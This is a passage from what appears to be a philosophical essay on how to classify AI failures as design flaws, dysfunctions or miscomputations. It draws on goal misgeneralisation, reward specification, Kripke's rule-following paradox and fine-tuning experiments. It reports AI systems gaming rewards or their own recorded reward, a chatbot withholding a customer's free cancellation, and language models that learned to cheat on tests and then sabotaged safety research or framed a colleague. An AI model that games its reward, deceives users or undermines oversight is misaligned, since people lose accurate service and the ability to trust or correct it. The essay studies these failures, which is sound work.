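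Either condition makes it hard to say that the boat malfunctions. Every copy of OpenAI's trained network goes in circles, so if the network is the type, racing is a phantom function and the boat has no real function that it fails to perform. One could choose a wider type, such as agents for playing CoastRunners, some of which could surely finish the course. Requiring a good reason seems more promising, because OpenAI had some reason to expect that a high score would mean a finished race. But it lost that reason when it saw the boat circling, so the boat would have lost the function of racing at the moment its failure became obvious, which can't be right. The natural repair is to ask what people could reasonably expect when they built the boat, but then its function depends on its history again.

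At the level of the whole system, the distinction between a design flaw and a dysfunction disappears. A kettle with a badly designed steam channel and a kettle with a corroded switch both fail to do what the user wants.

The distinction still partly holds for a system's components. Suppose corrupted weights leave the coin agent unable to jump over obstacles. Jumping helped it get coins, so whatever part of the network controlled jumping is dysfunctional because it no longer makes that contribution. If someone only moves the coin, every part still does what it did before. The disposition to run right, which used to bring the agent to the coin, still makes it run right. The agent as a whole fails although none of its parts has failed, so it is fair to call this a design flaw.

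The part of the boat's network that times each turn to reach the targets as they reappear contributes nothing to finishing the course. It therefore has no function in relation to racing and cannot malfunction, even though it is one of the main reasons the boat never finishes.

Williams does not specify which contribution is a part's "characteristic" one, and the answer affects what counts as a dysfunction. If it is what the same part does in most copies, then a fault that a developer introduces into a million copies by compressing the network is not a dysfunction. If it is what the part did before compression, the fault is a dysfunction, but only in light of the network's past. Williams wants component functions to be independent of training history. They may well be independent of training, but whether a part has lost an ability seems to depend on what it could do earlier.

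### Kripke's paradox and the designer's intention

If people's purposes set the standard, the designer's are the obvious candidate. In two leading theories of computational artefacts, Turner's and Primiero's, a program's function comes from its functional specification, a formal statement of what its designer wants it to do. Manganini argues that a specification cannot determine a program's function, adapting a paradox about language that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein.

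Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125, believing that you are following the same rule as before. A sceptic suggests that by "+" you always meant a different rule, which Kripke calls quaddition:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57,\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If that was your rule, you should have answered 5. All your past answers fit both rules, so they do not show which one you meant. Kripke considers other facts that might settle it, including your mental images and your dispositions to answer in certain ways, and rejects them all. He concludes that there is no fact about what you meant, which is a stronger claim than that nobody can find out.

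Manganini applies the paradox to a set of traffic lights where a road called North meets one called East. The designer wants cars to cross safely and writes this specification:

$$\Box\,(\text{North} = \text{Red} \,\lor\, \text{East} = \text{Red}).$$

The box means "always" and $\lor$ means "or", so the formula requires at least one light to be red at all times. But it protects drivers only if "Red" means red, and nothing in the symbol prevents it from meaning green. A definition would only add more symbols with the same problem. The designer has to *mean* red by "Red", and Kripke denies that there are facts about what someone means by a symbol. If he is right, nothing determines which function the lights are supposed to perform.

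Watching a machine's outputs would not show whether it is working correctly, because it produces a finite number of them before it wears out, and any of them might result from a breakdown. Kripke pointed out that even a melting wire is a fault only if the designer did not want it to melt.

The finite record resembles the coin agent's training, which fitted two rules equally well. The coin case is easier because moving the coin was enough to distinguish those rules, whereas Kripke's sceptic can invent another deviant rule after any test.

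Kripke's own solution appeals to other people. We can say that Jones means addition by "+" if Jones's answers agree with ours often enough. The agreement entitles us to say it, though no fact in Jones's head makes it true. Manganini similarly proposes that an artefact's function rests on agreement among the people who use it.

Manganini takes Kripke's disputed premise for granted, but even if it is true, it is unclear why many people should succeed where one designer fails. She gives up only intentions about what symbols mean and keeps practical ones, such as a pedestrian's wish to cross the road safely, which the pedestrian need not put into words. But the designer also had a practical intention, that cars should cross safely, before writing any formula. If the pedestrian's unspoken wish can help set the standard, so can the designer's. A sceptic could also ask what makes the pedestrian's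 wish a wish to cross safely, rather than a wish to cross safely until next Tuesday. So if the paradox threatens anyone's intentions, it seems to threaten everyone's. A more ordinary reason to look beyond the designer is that other people make demands on a system, and the designer often ends up accommodating them.

### Correctness as agreement among users

Buda and Primiero developed this observation into a theory of "user levels" in 2024. Buda and colleagues then extended it to machine learning, alongside their taxonomy of errors. They count as a user anyone whose demands help to shape a system, including designers, programmers, manufacturers, regulators and customers. A system is pragmatically correct if and only if everything its users do with it and ask of it converges in the specification. The specification records the uses that people have reconciled so far, and changes when they find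 new ones.

Manganini returns to the traffic lights. A small hardware fault keeps one light red for a few seconds too long, so cars on both roads briefly have to wait. Pedestrians, whom the designer never considered, notice the pause and start to cross. Other people copy them, and eventually the designer may build the pause into the system. Manganini judges that the lights are functioning correctly, because two red lights satisfy the requirement that at least one is red. If only the designer's original intention counts, the pause is a fault until the designer adopts it.

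Her verdict doesn't follow from the definition of correctness, because she says that the designer and the pedestrians have conflicting requirements before the redesign, so their demands have not converged. She has shown only that nobody had forbidden the pause. That matters for Buda and colleagues' definition of a *pragmatic miscomputation*, which occurs when a system allows something that results from an unusual use and that the specification explicitly disallows. A use that nobody foresaw is not yet an error, so many things a system does will be neither correct nor miscomputations.

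They support the definition with two events from 2000. Tatsuo Horiuchi, a Japanese retiree who did not want to pay for paint or graphics software, began making pictures with the line and fill tools in Excel. In Manila, a student named Onel de Guzman wrote the ILOVEYOU virus, which arrived as an email attachment, copied itself to everyone in the victim's address book and stole passwords. It affected about a tenth of the computers connected to the internet. The software's designers had planned for neither use. Afterwards they improved Excel's drawing tools and made their software block downloaded macros (small programs inside documents) by default. Under the definition, only the virus is a miscomputation, because the designers accepted Horiuchi's use and forbade de Guzman's.

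Classing Excel art and a virus together as unintended side effects does seem wrong, and Buda and colleagues' definition avoids this, but it gets the timing wrong. They say the original specification did not exclude what de Guzman did. By their definition, then, the computers he infected in 2000 did not miscompute until someone changed the rules, after the passwords had been stolen.

The same problem affects most specification errors, which usually happen because nobody thought to forbid something. OpenAI had no rule against circling in a lagoon, and Hollander's delivery robot broke no requirement. Trained networks raise a further difficulty. Buda and colleagues hold that a trained network has no functional specification of its own, and Manganini accepts that its designer cannot forbid a behaviour by editing a specification, but can only discourage it by changing how the network learns.

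For machine learning, Buda and colleagues therefore add two kinds of error that apply even when nothing explicitly forbids the behavior. An implementation miscomputation occurs when the data, the training process, the model or its output badly implements what the designer intended. An instruction miscomputation occurs when the output conflicts with what the end user asked for or knows.

They illustrate both kinds of miscomputation with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which they tested 64 times between August 2024 and May 2025. When they asked for a person holding a spoon or a fork, they got realistic photographs of varied people, but when they asked for a person holding a knife, they got cartoonish male characters, one of them a tomato, holding wooden spoons. They suspect that automatic measures against violent or racially biased images caused this, because adding "in the kitchen" brought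 back the photographs and the knives. The missing knife is an instruction miscomputation, and the cartoon style and the absence of women are implementation miscomputations.

Both the boat and the coin agent are implementation miscomputations, because training produced something other than what the designers intended. They differ in where the error started. Buda and colleagues describe a chain from the real world through the training data and the training process to the model and its users, and errors can enter or grow at any link. OpenAI's reward was part of the training process, and the badly placed coins were part of the training data. Both errors arose before the network was finished, so the chain gives no reason to call one a design flaw and the other a dysfunction.

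### One chatbot, three purposes

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose chatbot to answer questions fully. A broadband company deploys it to keep customers from leaving, and tells it to offer them a discount and never mention that they can cancel for free in the first two weeks. A customer in her second week asks for the cheapest way to cancel. The chatbot offers her three months at half price and doesn't tell her that she can cancel for free.

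On Williams's account, the chatbot has a function from each of the three parties. It performs the company's and fails the other two, so it is both working and malfunctioning, and the account has no rule for deciding which verdict matters more. The same conflict applies to the chatbot's components. Any part of the network that withholds the information about free cancellation contributes to the company's purpose, so withholding it is that part's function, even though the part only obstructs the customer's purpose.

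The other standards give different results, and several of them change if the chatbot disobeys the company and tells her about the free exit.

| Standard | It leaves out the free exit | It mentions the free exit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's purpose | Malfunction | Works |
| The company's purpose | Works | Malfunction |
| The customer's purpose | Malfunction | Works |
| Convergence of all users | Not correct | Not correct |
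| Pragmatic miscomputation | No, since nobody has forbidden it | Yes, if the company's ban is in the specification |
| Implementation miscomputation | Yes, if the developer is the designer | Yes, if the company is the designer |
| Instruction miscomputation | Yes | No |

(For pragmatic miscomputation, the table ignores the condition that the use be unusual, since customers often ask how to cancel. Buda and colleagues also drop it when they sum up their definition.)

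Whether the company's ban is in the specification is a harder question than it looks. Manganini describes the specification as a collection of uses that is "maximally consistent", meaning that nothing more could go in without a contradiction. Write $D$ for the developer's demand, $B$ for the broadband company's and $C$ for the customer's. $D$ and $C$ are compatible, but $B$ conflicts with each of them, so there are two maximally consistent collections:

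$$\{D, C\} \quad\text{and}\quad \{B\}.$$

Mentioning the free exit is a miscomputation if the specification is $\{B\}$, but it is what the chatbot should do if the specification is $\{D, C\}$. Consistency alone does not determine which specification is correct, and the theory does not decide by majority.

In practice, whoever can enforce a rule usually decides whose purpose counts. Suppose that on Tuesday a regulator starts requiring companies to tell customers about free cancellation whenever they ask. The company's demand no longer counts, and the rule explicitly forbids leaving out the free option. The chatbot has the same weights and gives the same evasive answer as on Monday, but the answer is now a miscomputation. Conduct often becomes illegal overnight in the same way. An engineer who examined the network would find nothing that broke on Tuesday, because only the rule changed.

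## Whether a wrong learned goal can be separated from a flawed objective

People who agree on what a system is for can still disagree about where it went wrong. The coin agent's builders wanted it to collect coins and rewarded it for doing so, but it ran past the coins. It seems natural to describe this as the agent departing from its objective. Another description is that the objective, as training measured it, was perhaps never about coins in particular, since the agent earned nearly all the available reward in its training levels. A little algebra supports the second description, though it doesn't cover every wrong goal.

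### Two goals with the same score

Suppose an agent trains on $N$ levels. Let $V^R(\pi, i)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ earns in level $i$ when the reward function is $R$. The training objective is the average:

$$J_R(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V^R(\pi, i).$$

Now take another reward function, $R'$, that agrees with $R$ about everything an agent could do in those $N$ levels. It may disagree with $R$ anywhere else. Since the two give equal rewards in every training level, $J_R$ and $J_{R'}$ are the same function. Let $\pi'$ be a policy that does as well as possible by $R'$ in every level, old or new. Then

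$$J_R(\pi') = J_{R'}(\pi') = \max_\pi J_{R'}(\pi) = \max_\pi J_R(\pi).$$

So a policy with the "wrong" goal gets the highest score that the "right" objective can give.

Suppose an agent trains on 100 levels and scores 1 for each level in which it gets the coin. If the coin is always at the end, "go to the end" and "go to the coin" both average 1.00, so the objective doesn't favour either goal. If someone moves the coin in two of the levels to places where an agent heading for the end will miss it, "go to the end" drops to 0.98 while "go to the coin" stays at 1.00, so the objective now favours going to the coin.

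Two objectives that tie on final scores can also produce the same network, because training adjusts the parameters using only the rewards the agent receives. The coin training could be repeated with the same levels and random numbers, but with a reward for reaching the right-hand end instead of the coin. If both versions gave the same rewards at the same moments, every adjustment would be the same, and so would the finished network. Yet by the usual definitions the original network has a misgeneralised goal, while its duplicate results from a specification error, because its builders wanted it to collect coins but rewarded something else. An etiological theorist who cares what the reward depended on may also have to attribute different functions to these identical networks.

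Many ties between reward functions are harmless, because a tie in training matters only if the tied goals lead to different behaviour elsewhere. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions under which two reward functions produce the same behaviour. If an agent uses a standard formula to choose better moves more often, the two may differ by potential-based shaping (the harmless kind from the boat example) and by shifts of reward between a move's possible results that leave the move's average reward unchanged. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere can be compatible with any policy, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes.

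### Three ways to get the wrong goal

One possible test is to compare how well the intended goal and the agent's learned goal each score on the training objective. On the same 100 invented levels, this comparison has three possible results.

| What earns the reward | Where the coin is | "Go to the end" | "Go to the coin" | If the agent learns "go to the end" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the end | Elsewhere in two levels | 1.00 | 0.98 | Specification error |
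| Getting the coin | Always at the end | 1.00 | 1.00 | Underspecification |
| Getting the coin | Elsewhere in two levels | 0.98 | 1.00 | Departure from the objective |

The boat is an example of specification error, because circling in the lagoon scored higher than racing. The coin agent is an example of underspecification. Only the agent in the last row learned something worse by the standard used to train it.

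D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, draw much the same line between specification error and underspecification. They treat underspecification as a property of the whole training pipeline and contrast it with structural failure, where the best-scoring predictor is itself the wrong one. Their example of structural failure is a network that diagnosed skin cancer partly from surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph didn't show, so a predictor that ignored the ink would have scored worse.

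Retraining a system with different random seeds is a practical way to detect underspecification. A structural failure should produce the same defect each time, but an underspecified pipeline can produce networks that behave quite differently in stress tests. "Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports such differences in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

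By that check, the coin agent's failure looks structural, because it was the same from several random starts. But the objective did not distinguish between reaching the coin and reaching the end, so something else must have consistently favoured the end. The likely explanation is inductive bias, with moving right being easier to learn than recognising a coin. So although variation between runs is good evidence of underspecification, uniform failure is only weak evidence against it.

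Agents also sometimes learn goals that depart from the training objective. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, and the researchers varied how often it was elsewhere. With standard training, the mice kept running to the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of levels. A task with keys and chests needed about the same share, but about 1 percent was enough when the misleading cue was a dish that usually held the cheese. The coin agent had improved greatly at 2 percent. A mouse that still ran to the corner after training with the cheese elsewhere in 1 percent of levels had a correct reward and some relevant experience, but it did not learn the goal that would have scored better.

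Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar in a maze. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged the region from one experiment to the next. The agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large, which they found somewhat surprising.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove why small gaps are risky. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour, and let $\varepsilon$ be how far below the best possible score training may stop. If no level is worth more than 1 and

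$$\alpha \le \varepsilon,$$

then some policy that fully pursues the wrong goal is good enough to pass. In the invented example $\alpha$ is 0.02, so an agent that heads for the end passes if training accepts anything within 0.05 of the best score. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, not that training will find it.

One example in Shah and colleagues lies close to the boundary between a wrong learned goal and a flawed objective. Their agent earned points for apples and lost points when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned nothing but destroyed a monster on contact. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its training rewarded apples and not shields,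 but an agent that overvalued shields lost very few points during training. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps learned to stop collecting shields once the monsters were gone.

As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing what training measures. They define regret as the gap between what a policy earns in a level and the most that any policy could earn there. In the invented example, heading for the end has an average regret of 0.02 but a regret of 1.00 in each level where it misses the coin. If an adversary keeps choosing the levels with the most regret, that average rises to 1.00. The researchers prove that a policy which comes close to minimising the worst-case regret also does well, by the true reward, on any mix of the available levels. Existing methods only approximate this minimisation, and although they did better than standard training in most of the experiments,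 they still failed when informative levels were too rare.

So redesigning the objective may fix a departure from it, and someone who thinks all misalignment is design error can blame the decision to use a plain average. It also isn't clear that the mouse has a dysfunction on the etiological view. If it never learned to fetch cheese from elsewhere, training had no such ability to preserve, and no part of the network has lost it. The verdict is firmer on the view that policies inherit functions from the training procedure. The mouse's policy is then supposed to suit the reward, and it falls short even in the levels where it trained, while the coin agent's policy fell short only outside its training levels.

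### Does the data belong to the specification?

The skin cancer network raises a problem for the test. The wrong predictor scored higher, so by that test the network's reliance on ink is a specification error. But the fault was in the photographs rather than the formula, so the specification was flawed only if it includes the data.

Shah and colleagues don't treat the training data as part of the specification. They call a specification correct if the feedback during training was correct, as it was for the coin agent. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) define alignment by the gap between the true objective and the "proxy" used for learning, which includes both a loss function and a distribution of data. Their example is a cow detector that is trained only on cows on grass and then fails to recognise a cow on sand. Its proxy is faulty even though its loss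 function is fine, and the coin agent's proxy would be faulty in the same way. They point out that such a failure can persist even if the learner finds the best possible answer on unlimited data from the same source.

They would replace the single proxy with many. Each is a requirement $(\ell, \mathcal{D}, \tau)$, made up of a loss function $\ell$, a distribution of examples $\mathcal{D}$ and the largest acceptable loss $\tau$. The aim is to find a system $h$ that minimises the chance of violating a requirement drawn from a larger population $\mathcal{T}$:

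$$\mathbb{P}_{(\ell,\mathcal{D},\tau)\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(h,x)] > \tau\,\Big].$$

Suppose one requirement covers levels with the coin at the end, another covers levels with the coin elsewhere, and each allows 5 percent failures. An agent that always runs to the end meets the first requirement and fails the second, and its excellent average no longer hides the failure. Developers can also hold some requirements back from training and test whether the system meets them. But someone has to supply a population of requirements that reflects what people want, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say remains an open problem.

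Alignment researchers had argued about this for years in terms of "outer" and "inner" misalignment. In 2020 John Wentworth claimed, in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, that if training succeeds in optimising its objective, any failure to generalise to deployment is an outer failure, meaning a fault in the objective. In the case of evolution, he classed birth control as an outer failure and masturbation as an inner one. This is apparently because our ancestors had no contraceptives, so selection could not act against their use, whereas masturbation was always possible. His distinction is close to the one between underspecification and departure from the objective.

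Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) instead classifies a failure by its main cause. The failure is outer if that cause was incorrect rewards in training, and inner if it was the learner's inductive biases. The coin agent's rewards were correct, so its failure is inner by Ngo's test, though outer by Wentworth's. Ngo and Wentworth agree about how the agent learned to run right. A different bias would probably have prevented the failure, and including a few different levels in training did prevent it, so there is little reason to single out either the bias or the levels as *the* cause.

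Rohin Shah, who led the work on goal misgeneralisation, came to think that researchers should stop sorting failures into outer misalignment (a flawed objective) and inner misalignment (a wrong learned goal). In *Pop quiz*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Shah describes putting two stories to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In the first, people train an AI to write code and reward it whenever they accept a change. They always judge its work correctly, but after deployment it forces humans to spend their days accepting useless changes. The second story only adds detail to the first: the AI had noticed it was in training and wrote useful code to win trust. Most of the researchers called the first story outer misalignment, and almost all called the second inner misalignment.

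Part of the difficulty is that the stories leave open whether the developers were rewarding useful code or whatever leads a person to click "accept". The two never differed in training, so choosing between them means deciding what reward the developers *would* have given in a situation that never arose. Shah thinks this is easy for the coin agent, because its reward was written in code and everybody agrees how to extend it. But a commenter on the post objects that a reward nobody ever gave has no influence on the finished model, so it makes little sense to classify the model's failures by it. The identical networks with different reward formulas are an example of this lack of influence.

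Another post, *on the confusion between inner and outer misalignment*, suggests simply deciding which responsibilities belong to the reward and which to the training process. People expect to have to tell a very general AI not to kidnap anyone, but they expect a narrow one to stay within its domain without being told.

It helps to distinguish the specification from the training objective. The data is always part of the training objective, because it determines which situations the objective averages over, but it is part of the specification only if people use it to state what they want, as they do when they train a system to imitate human drivers. Nobody put the coin at the end of every level to indicate that reaching the end was the goal. So Shah and colleagues are right that the coin agent's specification contained no false statement, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua are right that the reward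 formula alone doesn't determine what training measured. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) seems to use both ideas when it describes a language model's reward as "correct but confounded", since the marked answers were always right but could also be identified by their position.

The learner's built-in preferences, or inductive biases, are distinct from the specification, although Langosco and colleagues write that a different inductive bias might be necessary "to specify" the intended behaviour. A bias helps determine which of several goals an agent learns when they fit the training reward equally well, but the agent can't satisfy or violate a bias as it can a reward. If the specification included everything that shapes the result, even the random numbers used in training, every trained network would match its specification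 perfectly. The claim that misalignment is always a design error would then be true, but only because no possible result could contradict it.

### Is there a right way to generalise?

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to pass through the red line on the way. The researchers say that the agent misgeneralised if it was meant to collect lines, but that the same agent would have generalised well if they had wanted yellow things.

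People on alignment forums have argued over whether the word "misgeneralisation" wrongly suggests that the training data has one natural continuation. One critic preferred "malgeneralization", to mean only that the outcome was unwelcome. A defender replied that programmers often say their software did the wrong thing, meaning that it didn't match the plan in their heads. Nobody takes this to imply that the code had a natural correct reading.

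Another objection is that the word "misgeneralization" suggests the system had the intended concept and extended it badly. Humans evolved under selection for having descendants, but their ancestors never pursued reproductive fitness itself. They had drives that used to lead to children, and condoms now let people satisfy some of those drives without having children. Fixing an AI of this kind would mean getting it to care about the intended goal at all, rather than correcting its understanding of that goal. Defenders of the term answer that "goal" here means only a goal that observers can attribute to behaviour. The coin agent acted like a coin collector in training and stopped doing so afterwards, whatever was going on inside it.

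That answer is fair for the definition Shah and colleagues use, which requires no inner representation. But it concedes to the critics that, if a goal is just a pattern in behaviour, the coin agent's behaviour in training fitted several goals at once, and nothing in the training picks out the coin as the one it should have kept. Calling the result misgeneralization therefore depends on what people wanted. For some objectives, it's unclear whether even that is enough to identify the right goal. For example, a reward based on how people respond to an answer has no obvious meaning where there are no people to respond.

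### Where the error comes in

Statistics has an older way to divide up a learner's mistakes. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use it to attack the assumption that a trained model actually satisfies the objective its developers specified. Take the average loss over all the situations the system will really meet, and compare four values of it. $L_0$ is the loss of the best possible function, and $L_1$ is the lowest loss that this particular network could reach. $L_2$ is the loss of the version of the network that does best on the training data, and $L_3$ is the loss of the version that training actually delivers. Then

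$$L_3 - L_0 = \underbrace{(L_1 - L_0)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{(L_2 - L_1)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{(L_3 - L_2)}_{\text{optimisation error}}.$$

Approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't represent every function. Estimation error arises because the training data is a sample of the world, often a biased one. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it has found the best parameters, sometimes on purpose. Maier and colleagues argue that all three are present in practice, so a model will miss its objective however well people specify it.

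The formula gives two answers about the source of the coin agent's error, because the training objective does not distinguish between heading for the end and seeking the coin. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent heading for the end misses the coin in 60 of every 100 levels it meets in use, a loss of 0.60, while a coin-seeking agent with the same network never misses, a loss of 0. There is then no approximation error. Both agents do perfectly on the training data, so either could supply $L_2$. The whole 0.60 is estimation error if we choose the agent that heads for the end, but optimisation error if we choose the coin-seeker, even though the algorithm found a perfect solution to the training problem.

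The example also contradicts the paper's claim that none of the three errors can be negative. If the agent that heads for the end supplies $L_2$ and training happens to produce the coin-seeker, the optimisation error is −0.60. Errors can therefore cancel, so the presence of one doesn't by itself prove that a model has missed its objective. Real models very likely do miss theirs, though, because exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence.

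Maier and colleagues treat the coin agent's kind of failure as both a wrong learned goal and a flawed objective. They report that some writers call the whole gap in the formula inner misalignment, and later say that estimation error can be seen as a second source of misspecification, because limited data specifies the objective for only some inputs. Their larger argument concerns Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it, and doesn't require choosing between the two classifications. In the mathematical results they rely on, which cover particular families of distributions, the effect of optimisation depends on how extreme the gap between the measure and the true goal can become compared with the goal itself, and the gap may come from either source.

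### A correct objective that trains badly

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption made so far, that a correct objective is a good one to train on, and found two applications where it was false.

Suppose doctors consider missing a case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm. The obvious way to align an AI that reads chest X-rays is to weight pneumonia cases 99 times as heavily in its training loss. Autor and colleagues compared this with training the same network on an unweighted loss and applying the weights to its predictions afterwards. They ran each method five times and judged both by the *weighted* loss on images the network hadn't seen.

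| Heavily weighted class | Trained with the weights | Weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (chest X-rays) | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| Infiltration (chest X-rays) | 0.214 | 0.211 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs) | 0.033 | 0.024 |

For every class they weighted, training on the doctors' own priorities gave higher, and therefore worse, scores by those priorities than applying the weights after training. Except for infiltration, a lung abnormality, the worst run with the weights applied afterwards beat the best run trained with them. The effect on final diagnoses was smaller, and for infiltration and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) there was no difference on average. The priorities still mattered, because an unweighted network with unadjusted predictions did worse than the weighted one.

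Autor and colleagues explain this by dividing the task into learning what an image shows and choosing what to say about it. If $q$ is the network's estimate of the chance of pneumonia and the weights are 99 to 1, the prediction that minimises the weighted loss is

$$p = \frac{99q}{99q + (1-q)}.$$

If $q$ is 0.10, $p$ is about 0.92, and if $q$ is 0.50, $p$ is 0.99. A network that learns to tell these patients apart has learned a lot about them, but its output and loss hardly change. The weights are right for making decisions, but over most of the range of $q$, learning to distinguish patients does little to reduce the loss.

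By the three-way test, this looks like a departure from the objective, because training on the weighted standard missed available predictions that were better by that same standard. The case isn't quite clean, since the test compares scores on the training data, while Autor and colleagues report scores on new images. Heavy weights also make a network depend on fewer examples, and only 0.3 percent of the training X-rays showed pneumonia, so some of the shortfall may be estimation error. The results cover only image classification, and Autor and colleagues don't claim that they extend to agents that act over time.

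Even so, the experiment shows that a formula can define success well and still steer training badly, though people expect one formula to do both. The weighted loss correctly expressed what the doctors wanted, so an engineer who used it would find no mistake by rereading the specification. The engineer would still have a design decision to correct, which was the choice to train on that loss.

### Ties that a better reward cannot break

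*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives three reasons why a misaligned goal might coincide with high reward throughout training. The reward may be wrong in a consistent way. Some feature of the environment may happen to accompany reward, as the end wall accompanied the coin. Or the system may learn a goal tied to the feedback mechanism itself, such as maximizing the score the supervisor records.

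A system can learn the goal of making its recorded reward high even if the reward function contains no mistake. Training has to use some recorded number, whatever the developers decide to reward. While the record is accurate, doing what earns the reward and making the record high score equally well, just as getting the coin and reaching the end did. Whatever the reward function, if the system gets a chance to alter the record during training, altering it scores at least as well as doing the task, and usually better.

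The three-way test would then classify this as a specification error because the wrong goal scores higher, even though the formula is perfect. One could accept that result by counting the recording equipment as part of the specification, or reject it by counting only the formula. Either way, the developers would have to protect the record, because rewriting the reward wouldn't help. Ngo and colleagues argue that this could happen in systems that, unlike the coin agent, know a good deal about their own training, but they do not test it experimentally.

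Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related result about honesty. They imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The reports leave out sunshine, which the developers can't observe either. One possible agent gives its best estimate of whether the sun shone, while another gives whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. If the developers' judgements are correct throughout training, both agents get perfect scores. Their answers differ only later, when the developers would be wrong and the AI's own estimate would be right.

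Researchers could distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level by moving the coin, because they could see where it was. Developers can't do the equivalent here, because they would need to mark answers about things they can't observe. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent. Their definition of a training strategy includes the objective, the choice of data and the learning algorithm. Such a strategy could still produce the honest agent by luck, or through an inductive bias that happens to favour honesty. The theorem also doesn't rule out success with methods that examine the inside of the network instead of only marking its answers.

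## What experiments on language models show

The boat agent and the coin agent each learned one game from scratch. A language model learns from a large amount of human writing before anyone trains it for a particular job, so training for the job can also change how it behaves elsewhere. Researchers can therefore teach a model the same behaviour under two different sets of instructions and test whether its behaviour in other situations differs.

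### Insecure code, with and without a good reason

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned language models on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without disclosing them. The models learned to write insecure code, and according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they also became toxic and gave harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

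Two control groups showed no such change: models trained on secure code, and models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The second control matters more because those models also learned to write insecure code, so the code alone can't have caused the broad misconduct. Training made the models worse in general only when the examples showed an assistant harming users by giving them insecure code without telling them, not when it was helping them by supplying flawed code for a lesson.

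This looks like underspecification by the three-case test. Fine-tuning scores a model on how well it predicts the assistant's replies, and the examples contain only requests for code. "Write insecure code" and "harm the user" predict the same replies, so the objective doesn't favor either one. They may not fit the examples exactly equally well, though. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules to find a model that fitted the narrow examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong case. Perhaps broad harmfulness fits the examples slightly better, or perhaps ordinary training rarely produces the narrower behavior.

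*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. On the etiological account, this would be closer to a dysfunction, as with the model that stopped refusing dangerous requests after training on code. But the teaching control is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because learning to write the same code should erode the safety training about as much in either condition. A defender could reply, correctly, that each adjustment to the weights depends on the request as well as the reply, but then the difference between the requests would explain most of the result.

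The size of the effect varies a good deal between models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), fine-tuning the open model Olmo-32B on the insecure code raised its misalignment rate by only about 4 percent.

### Cheating with and without permission

Betley and colleagues gave their models examples to imitate, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning on programming tasks where a model could pass the tests without solving the problem (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. MacDiarmid and colleagues then added an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable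 during training, a technique known as inoculation prompting. The models still learned to cheat but didn't develop the wider misconduct.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems and altered the tests to require wrong answers, so that only cheating was rewarded. They trained one group of models with a prompt that described the available cheats, a second group with the same prompt plus a statement such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", and a control group on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed. They ran the training five times in each condition and scored the finished models on ten measures of misconduct, such as whether a model working as a trading assistant would frame a human colleague to expand its own role. The first group scored clearly worse than the control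 group. The second group, which had been told that cheating was acceptable, scored about the same as the control group.

The reward was the same with and without permission, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. The rule for adjusting a network shows how this is possible. Write $x$ for the programming problem, $c$ for the instructions that come with it and $a$ for the model's answer. The reward $R(x,a)$ ignores the instructions, but the adjustment does not:

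$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, c).$$

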